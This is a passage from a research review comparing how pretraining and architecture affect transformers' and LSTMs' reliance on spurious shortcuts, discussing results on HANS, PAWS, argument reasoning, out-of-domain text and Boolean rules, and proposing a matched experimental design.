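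To find a hidden tendency toward the shortcut, researchers would need to compare how quickly the shortcut appears in models with different starting weights, including a randomly initialized copy of the same transformer. Neither the BERT probes nor the prompting experiments included such a copy. The randomly initialized model would probably need far more than a few hundred examples to learn the task at all, so researchers should compare models at the same accuracy as well as with the same amount of finetuning data.

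## Separating architecture from pretraining

On QNLI, RoBERTa showed much weaker evidence of bias than an LSTM trained from scratch. The two models differ in both architecture and pretraining, so either could be responsible. Comparing a pretrained transformer with the same transformer trained from scratch isolates the effect of pretraining. Comparing a transformer with a recurrent network isolates the effect of architecture only if both had the same pretraining or neither had any.

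Most studies vary architecture and pretraining together, comparing a pretrained transformer with a recurrent network that lacks the same pretraining. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used a task about arguments, and *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used text from unfamiliar sources. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) added a transformer trained from scratch. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared the two architectures without pretraining.

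| Study | Recurrent, from scratch | Recurrent, pretrained word vectors | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | LSTM | | | RoBERTa |
| Steed and colleagues | | | RoBERTa design | RoBERTa |
| McCoy and colleagues | | ESIM | | BERT |
| Niven and Kao | | LSTM | | BERT |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | | LSTM | | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Tu and colleagues | | ESIM | BERT design | BERT, RoBERTa |
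| Bhattamishra and colleagues | LSTM | | Small transformers | |

ESIM is a natural language inference model built on a bidirectional LSTM. Its standard version starts from GloVe word vectors, which were trained on a very large outside corpus, so it has some pretraining, but only for individual words.

Some recurrent networks are also fully pretrained, such as ELMo and ULMFiT (both 2018), which are built on LSTMs pretrained to predict words in a large corpus. None of the studies in the table tests such a network, so they can't show how pretraining changes a recurrent network's shortcuts, or how the architectures compare when both are pretrained.

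### HANS scores by rule

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. DA treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. The last three columns show accuracy on the pairs that contradict each rule.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
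| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were right on at least 93 per cent of the pairs that agree with the rules, so they were answering "entailment" almost every time. BERT did better than ESIM on all three rules. The advantage on lexical overlap is probably real, since even the worst of the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen later finetuned scored 5 per cent. But the 2-point difference on the subsequence rule is well within the variation between BERT runs.

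BERT's successes were also concentrated in a few kinds of sentence. It was right on half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where the first sentence does not entail the second. It was wrong on every pair that swaps subject and object.

The researchers expected each architecture to tend toward the rule closest to how it processes sentences, with recurrent networks favoring the subsequence rule and tree-based models the constituent rule. The scores don't match this prediction. ESIM failed about equally on the test cases for all three rules, which is consistent with a single overlap rule because every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise. SPINN did better than ESIM on the constituent cases, although it was less accurate on MNLI.

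McCoy and colleagues conclude from SPINN's results that MNLI contains some evidence against the rules, and that a model's architecture affects whether it can use that evidence. This seems plausible, but SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence. For HANS, the researchers built those trees from the templates, so SPINN had information that the other models lacked.

ESIM's recurrent architecture doesn't prevent it from answering HANS correctly. After training on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, ESIM and BERT both reached 100 per cent on the pairs that contradict each rule. They differed more when each template was tested after training without it. BERT averaged 56 per cent and ESIM 35 per cent on the 15 templates that contradict a rule, and they averaged 73 and 71 per cent respectively on the 15 that agree with one.

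BERT therefore seems better at generalising from some counterexamples to others. However, the results vary widely between individual templates. On one, ESIM scored 100 per cent and BERT 17 per cent, while on another, ESIM scored 4 per cent and BERT 93 per cent.

### BERT with and without pretraining

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's advantage could come from its pretraining. Tu and colleagues tested this by training BERT-base from random weights alongside the pretrained models. They trained each of these models for 20 epochs with five seeds. They took the ESIM scores from earlier papers. The PAWS scores are for a set of 677 question pairs made from QQP.

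| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| BERT-base, random start | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points with the architecture unchanged. Without pretraining, BERT and ESIM scored within a point of each other. Taken at face value, these scores mean that BERT's whole advantage over ESIM on HANS comes from pretraining.

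However, overall accuracy on HANS can't separate BERT from ESIM if both rely heavily on overlap, because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 per cent. The randomly initialized BERT may also have scored 50 per cent for a different reason, since it was 10 points less accurate than ESIM on MNLI. Separate scores for the pairs that contradict the rules would help to compare the two models.

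QQP allows a fairer comparison. The random-start BERT and ESIM differed by only 2.3 points on QQP and 1.7 points on PAWS. With 677 pairs, each PAWS score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gap is not clear evidence of a difference due to architecture.

With pretraining, BERT-base was nearly 8 points more accurate on QQP but 4.5 points less accurate on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS requires more counterexamples than QQP contains. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar. Models finetuned on each test's own examples quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but struggled to reach 90 per cent on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples.

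### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues proposed that pretrained models do better on HANS because they learn more from the few MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, about 0.2 per cent of the training set. (The count of 261 by McCoy and colleagues used a different method.)

To test the idea, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pairs before finetuning. For comparison, they removed the same numbers of pairs at random. Random removal had little effect on HANS accuracy, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it significantly for every pretrained model. With 6.4 per cent of the training data removed this way, most pretrained models were near chance, like the models with no pretraining. RoBERTa-large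 did slightly better.

This is good evidence that the benefit of pretraining depends on what is in the task data. It is weaker evidence about how few counterexamples a model needs, because 6.4 per cent of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of which have only partial overlap. Unlike random removal, removing only non-entailment pairs also makes entailment slightly more common in the remaining data.

Tu and colleagues removed far fewer examples in an experiment with QQP. They first trained BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, which raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1 to 45.9 per cent. They then deleted 228 non-duplicate pairs with complete word overlap from QQP's 364,000 training pairs.

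| Pairs removed | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3% |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0% |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3% |

Deleting 228 counterexamples from QQP, fewer than one in a thousand of its pairs, removed most of the gain from the extra datasets. Deleting similar counterexamples from MNLI made little difference, so the model needed counterexamples from the task it was tested on. Training on the other datasets apparently helped it learn from the QQP counterexamples.

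The HANS scores by rule fit the same explanation. About 85 per cent of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI concern the general overlap rule. Pretrained BERT-base scored 75.8 per cent on that part of HANS, 59.1 on the constituent part and 52.7 on the subsequence part. These scores include the pairs that agree with each rule, so a model that always answered "entailment" would again score 50.

The same test would work for "nobody". SNLI has 13 training pairs that are counterexamples to this cue, and researchers could finetune RoBERTa with and without them. If the shortcut became much stronger without the 13 pairs, RoBERTa must have been learning from them. Training an LSTM on both versions would show whether a recurrent network without pretraining learns less from the same pairs. A few of the 13 may be mislabelled, so the test would also need new counterexamples with reliable labels.

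### The same cue words in a test of argument

A pretrained transformer can also be better at exploiting cues. Niven and Kao studied a task where a model is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

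The word "not" helps predict the right answer. In 64 per cent of the examples it occurs in only one of the two statements, and that statement is right 61 per cent of the time. To see how much the models relied on such cues, Niven and Kao also trained them on the two statements without the claim or the reason. They ran each model 20 times.

| Model | Full argument, mean | Full argument, best | Statements alone, mean | Statements alone, best |
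|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 67.1% | 77.0% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Two-way LSTM | 55.2% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 57.7% |
| Average of word vectors | 56.4% | 59.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |

All three models did about as well on average without the claim and reason as with them. Given only the statements, BERT averaged nearly 16 points above chance, compared with 5 for the LSTM. BERT also seems to have depended less on "not" than the other models. Niven and Kao infer this from the examples that were easy for BERT, and suggest that it had learned when to ignore "not" and use other cues. They don't report the figures behind this comparison.

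They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each example with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For instance, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right choice becomes the statement that other search engines redirect to Google. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so a model that uses only the statements should score 50 per cent whatever it has learned.

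The result for the full argument is more informative. BERT averaged 50.4 per cent, with a best run of 53.3, so it had evidently not learned how the claim bears on the choice. Niven and Kao say that all their models were at chance on the balanced data, but they give scores only for BERT, so we can't compare the LSTM's scores before and after balancing.

The paper is also inconsistent about the training data for this test. BERT was trained on the original examples according to the text, but on balanced ones according to the results caption. The text is probably right, since a footnote reports that training on the negated examples produced scores above chance, through cues that combine claims and statements. If so, the result shows that BERT relied on cues after ordinary training, not that it would fail to learn the task from balanced data.

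Comparing BERT-large with the LSTM doesn't show whether architecture or pretraining made BERT better at using the cues, and BERT-large's much greater size could also explain the difference. The dataset has only 1,210 original training examples, so a randomly initialized BERT might learn almost nothing from it. This makes the dataset a poor choice for testing the missing combinations of architecture and pretraining.

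### Accuracy on text from new sources

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on text from one source and tested them on text from another, where cues specific to the first source should be less useful, rather than testing particular shortcuts. For example, they trained on IMDb's long film reviews by ordinary viewers and tested on SST-2's short extracts from professional reviews. Each cell in the table shows the score on the original source, then on the new one. The last row gives correlations multiplied by 100, and the other rows give accuracies.

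| Training → test source | LSTM, word2vec vectors | LSTM, GloVe vectors | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| American → Italian restaurants (Yelp) | 88.0 → 86.4 | 88.0 → 89.2 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 93.0 → 91.8 |
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |

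The first row is the most useful, because the LSTM with GloVe vectors and BERT-base were almost equally accurate on IMDb. On SST-2, the LSTM lost 11.4 points and BERT lost about 4. The LSTM's larger loss is hard to explain by a general weakness at the task. On the Yelp reviews, where only the type of restaurant changed, neither architecture lost much.

Changing the LSTM's word vectors from word2vec to GloVe raised its accuracy on SST-2 by 16 points but hardly changed its accuracy on IMDb. Even pretraining that covers only single words can therefore make a large difference to how well a recurrent network generalizes.

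Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the amount of pretraining text alone explains the transformers' advantage, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. They suggest that the variety of the text may contribute. The pretraining task may also contribute, since GloVe learns one fixed vector per word, while BERT also learns to combine words in context. The study didn't include a transformer trained from scratch, so it can't separate these explanations from an effect of architecture.

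A drop in accuracy on new text is also weak evidence of a shortcut, since vocabulary, length and topic all change at once. The advantage of pretrained models may depend on the kind of change. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models, including LSTMs, on noisy data.

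### Transformers and LSTMs on simple rules

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the architectures on artificial data, with no pretraining for either. The inputs were strings of bits (zeros and ones), and the model had to learn a rule that gives each string one of two labels. The researchers describe rules by their sensitivity, the probability that changing one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the label:

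$$S(f) = \Pr_{x,i}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For strings of three bits, three simple rules have these sensitivities:

| Rule | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The label is the first bit | 1/3 |
| The label is whichever bit value is more common | 1/2 |
| The label says whether the number of ones is even | 1 |

The first rule has low sensitivity because flipping either of the other two bits never changes the label. For a 40-bit string, its sensitivity would be 1/40. Under the last rule, flipping any bit changes the label.

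Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels to find out which rules the models tend to learn. Many rules fit such data perfectly. Both architectures began with low-sensitivity rules and moved to more sensitive ones as training went on. Once they fitted every example, the transformers' rules were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

The architectures also differed on rules that depend on only a few bits. When the label depended on whether four particular bits out of 40 contained an odd number of ones, transformers learned the rule from 30,000 examples. LSTMs fitted the training examples perfectly but stayed close to chance on new examples. When the label depended on all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the rule and transformers did not.

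The rule most similar to a word cue is one in which the label depends on a single bit. The researchers tested it with strings of 100 to 700 bits and mislabelled 10 to 30 per cent of the training examples. Transformers still learned the rule and applied it almost perfectly to new strings. LSTMs memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, and their accuracy on new strings fell below 75 per cent once the strings were long enough.

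Ignoring exceptions is correct in these experiments, but in SNLI it would produce the shortcut, because a model that treats the 13 unusual "nobody" pairs as errors will learn that "nobody" means contradiction. The results therefore suggest that a transformer without pretraining could be more prone to word shortcuts than an LSTM. If so, the HANS results suggest that pretraining counters this tendency by helping transformers learn from exceptions they might otherwise ignore.

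This analogy is loose. The single-bit rule was the only rule to find, whereas SNLI also contains evidence for a better one. The bit that mattered was always in the same position, but "nobody" can appear anywhere in a sentence. The strings LSTMs failed on were also much longer than most SNLI pairs.

Bhattamishra and colleagues report two results that weaken the analogy further. The architectures performed similarly on related tasks with strings of varying length, which are more like sentences. On two sets of film reviews, the transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

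*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers' preference for low-sensitivity rules makes some Boolean rules harder to learn when the training data has errors in the input bits instead of the labels. It reports that LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean rules from such data, while transformers learned some rules but not others.

### Matching size, tuning and accuracy

Differences in size, tuning or overall accuracy can confound a comparison of architectures even when neither model is pretrained. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, show how to control for some of these differences, although they compared training objectives instead of architectures. They asked whether a classifier that models the input for each label relies less on shortcuts than one that predicts the label directly.

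The main comparison used two small networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters. Both had the same width, depth, optimiser, batch size and stopping rule. The data contained a genuine feature, a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and random noise. The network that modelled the input did worse on examples where the spurious feature was misleading. Size could hardly explain this, since that network was 6 per cent larger than the other.

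Kasa and colleagues then compared BERT with GPT-2 on real text and found a similar pattern. These models differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so they treat the result as evidence about commonly used models, not about what causes the difference. Studies of transformers and LSTMs would be easier to interpret if they also separated matched comparisons from unmatched ones.

Total parameter counts can be misleading when vocabularies are large. More than 20 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters are word vectors, so it makes sense to match the rest of the network separately. Correcting for size afterwards is also unsafe, because the effect of size varies from test to test. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-large beat BERT-base by 9 points on HANS, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger BERT models lost just as much accuracy on new sources as smaller ones. *Navigating the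 Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not reliably more robust to shortcuts.

Identical settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits an LSTM may be wrong for a transformer. Giving each model the same amount of hyperparameter search is fairer. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this by trying learning rates from 0.1 down to one millionth, with a range of depths and widths for both architectures.

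Comparisons between models also need to account for training time. When Tu and colleagues finetuned BERT-base, its MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. Two models chosen for their best MNLI scores could therefore be at quite different stages of unlearning the overlap rule. Measuring both accuracy and reliance on the shortcut throughout training would let researchers compare models at equal accuracy. This is still imperfect, since a strong model stopped early may differ from a weaker one that has finished training.

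A planted cue would make the measurement cleaner, because researchers can set its strength. Zhou and colleagues inserted the word "honestly" into online comments labelled with one of four emotions. Unlike "nobody" in SNLI, "honestly" should have no bearing on the right answer. It appeared in none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. BERT scored 91.4 per cent on test comments with the same pattern and 20.3 per cent when the pattern was reversed.

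They used only pretrained transformers, but the same data would work for all four cells. A transformer and an LSTM of similar size could each learn the task once from random weights and once after pretraining on the same corpus. Both would need the same pretraining exercise, such as predicting the next word. ELMo and BERT would not do as the pretrained pair, because they differ in their pretraining text and exercise as well as their architecture. If $R$ is the loss of accuracy when the cue is reversed, the researchers could then calculate

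$$(R_{\text{transformer, scratch}} - R_{\text{transformer, pretrained}}) - (R_{\text{LSTM, scratch}} - R_{\text{LSTM, pretrained}})$$

A value near zero would mean that pretraining reduces reliance on the cue by about the same amount in both architectures. A clearly positive value would mean that it reduces reliance more in transformers. Each cell would need several runs because the result combines the chance variation from all four cells.

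The same design could include state-space models. Amos and colleagues found that self-pretraining nearly eliminated the accuracy gap between a transformer and the state-space model S4. Adding S4 to the design would show whether the two architectures also come to rely on the same cues.
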